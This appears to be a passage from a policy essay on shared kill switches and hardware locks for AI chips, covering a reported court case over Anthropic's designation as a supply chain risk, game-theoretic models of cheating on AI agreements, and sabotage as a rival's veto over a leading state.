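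Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but its security argument is reasonable. If every chip contains the same switch, one flaw could let an attacker stop all of them.

A Chinese buyer would have trouble checking that the chips "do not" have kill switches. Congress, as well as Nvidia, has a say in whether they "should not." CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* says that the Chip Security Act, the pending bill on tracking exported chips, would mandate a kill switch in them. This overstates the version that a House committee passed, which might not require any lock. But that might not reassure a Chinese buyer much, since a later law could require more.

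The article draws a comparison with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. The next year, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the government out. The article mistakenly describes the flaw as one that let outsiders exploit the backdoor. The actual flaw is more relevant to a shared lock on AI chips, because an owner could escape the lock while appearing to comply with it.

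### Influence without a switch

A company can have power over a product without building a switch into it. The US government argued this about Anthropic in 2026, and a federal appeals court accepted the argument.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), demanded that the company permit all lawful uses, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department then ordered its removal within 180 days. The government argued that Anthropic might shut off Claude at any time because of its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

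Hegseth relied on a 2018 law about government purchases of information technology. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or "deny" its function, among other things. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and similar bad actors. It also said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'".

On 25 September, two of the three judges sided with the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit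 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. On the missing kill switch, the judges answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

This is accurate as a description of power. A customer can refuse a supplier's updates, but its product then falls steadily further behind everyone else's. A company that wrote the software for a lock on AI chips would have the same power, whoever held the keys.

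The legal conclusion is more doubtful. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought words such as "sabotage" showed that Congress was concerned with deception, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that dislikes the ruling, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "deny" to mean no more than declining to grant or allow something. Henderson objected that this reading makes any contractor a supply chain risk if it is willing to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable.

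The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August, a federal court in California set aside a separate designation of Anthropic, which Hegseth had made under a narrower law.

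If the ruling stands, it could make shared keys harder for the United States to accept. A foreign government that can withhold a signature from a chip can "deny" its function, and on the majority's reading the government's reason would not matter. The law permits such exclusions but does not require them, so a future secretary could bar chips with a shared lock from military systems, the systems rival states would most want the lock to cover.

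### Building a lock with a rival

Aarne and Petrie's first remedy for mistrust is an open design. They doubt that existing commercial designs would be good enough, because chip companies hurry products to market and buyers can't easily judge how secure those products are. Publishing the design may not satisfy everyone, because outsiders can struggle to spot a subtle weakness in a finished design. Some people have suspected the National Security Agency of planting such weaknesses in two American encryption standards. If engineers from rival states designed the technology together and had to justify each choice to one another, a choice with a hidden purpose would be harder to defend.

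This matters most for the sealed enclosure around the chip. Engineers can check someone else's software and circuit designs quite thoroughly, but the science of physical defences is less mature. Rival blocs could therefore build several nested enclosures. Alternatively, bloc A could build the enclosures for B's chips and B those for A's, giving each a good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this swap to the processor that checks licences, because A could plant a flaw in it and later use that flaw to restrict B's chips.

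Joint inspection would continue in the factory. Machines there could be set to make only the agreed design unless an international official approved a change. Testers independent of the manufacturer would check finished processors at randomly chosen sites. Customers would receive a random mix of devices, so a state that had sabotaged one batch could not arrange to buy it.

Countries outside the two blocs could rely on such a lock as long as they believed the blocs would not collude. But a country such as Brazil might fear that they would, since rivalry between the blocs is an imperfect protection against domination. A Brazilian engineer in the factory would help guard against hidden flaws, but not against a halt that both blocs openly supported.

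### A keyholder with a secret bypass

Inspection is better at catching deliberate sabotage than unintended flaws. In the earlier example of blocs A, B and C, C could secretly discover a way to unlock its own chips.

C's models start to improve suspiciously fast. A and B want to relax the limits on their own chips to keep up, but they need C's signature. C refuses, saying that relaxing the limits would be dangerous. A and B can keep their chips running by extending the old rules, but they would still be under limits that C has escaped. C is now using a veto meant to protect it from the other two to keep its lead over them.

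Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of this could make shared locks unacceptable to important states. The danger depends partly on how quickly C can free its chips from the lock. If C had to tamper with each chip by hand, its lead would grow slowly, but a method that worked on all of them at once could give it a huge advantage.

An agreement could let A and B release themselves without C's signature if C had cheated. Someone other than A and B would have to decide whether C had cheated, or they could escape the rules by accusing it falsely. An independent panel could decide, but it would need evidence, which C would be working hard to hide if it had cheated.

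States could instead agree to limits without locks and only check each other's compliance. If one state were caught cheating, the others could abandon the limits at once, so it would gain less from cheating first. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect this kind of agreement to be more stable if the checks work. But it could also collapse suddenly, because every state would have plenty of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

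Locks make leaving slower because a state that wanted to leave openly would have to manufacture new chips without them, giving the others time to respond. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could spread the supply chain so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone. By comparison, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

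A slow exit has a drawback for anyone worried about arbitrary power, because it also traps a state that the other keyholders are treating unfairly.

### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rival states would keep an agreement. Life under the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. The other quantities are:

- U(W), the value of winning the AI race
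- P(doom), the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides
- P(W|D), the probability that a state wins if it is the first to break the agreement, assuming no catastrophe

Neither state gains by cheating as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Cooperation then holds if the first state to cheat would have less than about a 74% chance of winning, since 1/(1.5 × 0.9) = 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56%, barely better than even odds.

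| Value of winning, U(W) | Limit at 5% risk of catastrophe | Limit at 10% risk | Limit at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 4 | 26% | 28% | 36% |

The results in the table depend heavily on the value of winning, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared only about keeping what it had would put the value near 1, while one that valued every extra bit of territory and resources equally would put it between 2 and 10. At 10, even a state with a 50% chance of winning would cheat unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 80%.

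The 10% figure comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. An uncontrolled race would presumably be riskier than that. But the model depends on how likely presidents and generals think such an outcome is, and they may well be more optimistic than researchers about a race they expect to win.

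The paper also contains an algebraic slip. It states that cooperation is stable whatever the cheater's chances of winning if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), but the correct condition is that P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W). If winning is worth 4, a 30% risk would deter any cheater under the paper's condition, but the table shows that a state with a 36% chance of winning would be tempted at that risk. Deterring every cheater would require a risk above 75%.

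The model counts defeat as no better than extinction, which makes cooperation look more attractive than it is, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Suppose a state gives defeat a value of 0.3 instead. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of winning above which cheating is worthwhile falls from 74% to 68% if winning is worth 1.5, and from 56% to 48% if it is worth 2, so in the second case an even chance is enough. The model also assumes that the agreement removes all the major risks. If a 5% chance of catastrophe remained under the agreement, the limit in the main example would fall from 74% to 70%.

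A more serious problem is that the condition assumes each state is sure the other will not cheat. In the main example, if the first state to cheat has a 70% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.945, slightly less than cooperating. But a state whose rival cheats first gets only 0.405, so it does better to cheat first if it sees more than about a 9% chance that its rival will. If cheating first gives only a 60% chance of winning, that threshold rises to about 41%. Fast detection therefore helps a lot, because it reduces both the gain from cheating and the fear of being second.

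### Why a leader would share its power

A state that is ahead faces a similar choice when it decides whether to sign. Aarne and Petrie say that joining could make sense even for a state with an 80% chance of winning. In their model, the risk of catastrophe must be above about 17% if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as an equal agreement, and above 37.5% if it is worth twice as much. A leader who put the risk at only 10% would refuse an equal agreement in both cases.

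The state that is behind could offer the leader a better deal. If winning is worth 2 and the risk is 10%, racing is worth 1.44 to the leader and 0.36 to its rival. Both would prefer an agreement worth 1.5 to the leader and 0.5 to the rival, perhaps because the leader got more computing power or a larger share of the profits. But if winning is worth more than about 2.2 to each of them, racing is worth more in total than the agreement's 2, and no division would satisfy both.

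The complaint about domination applies again if the treaty's terms are unequal, because the leader would keep much of its advantage with its rival's signed agreement. The rival might still accept those terms, because the alternative is worse.

The leader may prefer to give other states a promise instead of a key. Aarne and Petrie distinguish guarantees that preserve the balance of power from guarantees of sovereignty. The first kind might cap the size of AI models, require states to share the best ones or give each bloc a veto. A sovereignty guarantee would restrict the leader less. It could keep developing AI if it promised not to build anything that would threaten other states, such as a missile defence that would make their nuclear weapons useless.

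Such a promise would be hard to check, because somebody would have to monitor most of the leader's research to be sure that no unexpected technology could do the same job. By the time such a technology appeared, the other states might also be too weak to object. They therefore have reason to insist on keys early, while their armies and economies still give them influence, and the leader has reason to delay.

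The leader's best reason to share control may be doubt that it will stay ahead. The United States agreed to have its voting power in the satellite organisation Intelsat reduced in the future, when everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. A government might also worry about its own successors and prefer a lock that no future president could control alone. Neither reason would do much to persuade a government that expected AI to make its lead permanent.

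### Sabotage as a veto without keys

Rivals might be able to stop the leader without its permission. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" and says that it already describes relations between the leading powers.

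If they are right, each capable rival already has something close to a veto over the leader's AI development, even without a purpose-built lock. Aarne and Petrie see the power to withhold chip licences as a less violent version of the same idea. In either case, a state that is behind could use its threat to make the leader slow down or share technology.

The sabotage version is much less reliable. The rival has to notice the project, recognise that it is dangerous and reach it in time, which is harder if the decisive progress comes from better algorithms inside a data centre that looks unchanged. An attack may also only delay the work. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran replaced them. A leader could also use its better AI to defend its data centres, so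 the veto might weaken when rivals most need it.

Mistakes would also be more serious, because a state cannot undo a missile strike the way it could renew a licence, and the country it hit may retaliate.

Even an unreliable threat of sabotage could change the leader's decision. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, which falls to 50% if sabotage succeeds, and sabotage succeeds half the time. Its overall chance is then 65%, below the 74% limit in Aarne and Petrie's main example, so it would do better to sign an equal agreement. If winning is instead worth 2, the leader would still prefer to race. The risk that sabotage starts a war gives both sides another reason to agree, if both take it seriously.

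A leader might then offer its rivals keys in return for a promise not to attack its data centres. The leader would face a more predictable veto, and its rivals would hold one that did not depend on their hackers. But the leader has no reason to offer this deal to countries that could not carry out such an attack. China might get a key this way, but Brazil and Nigeria probably would not.
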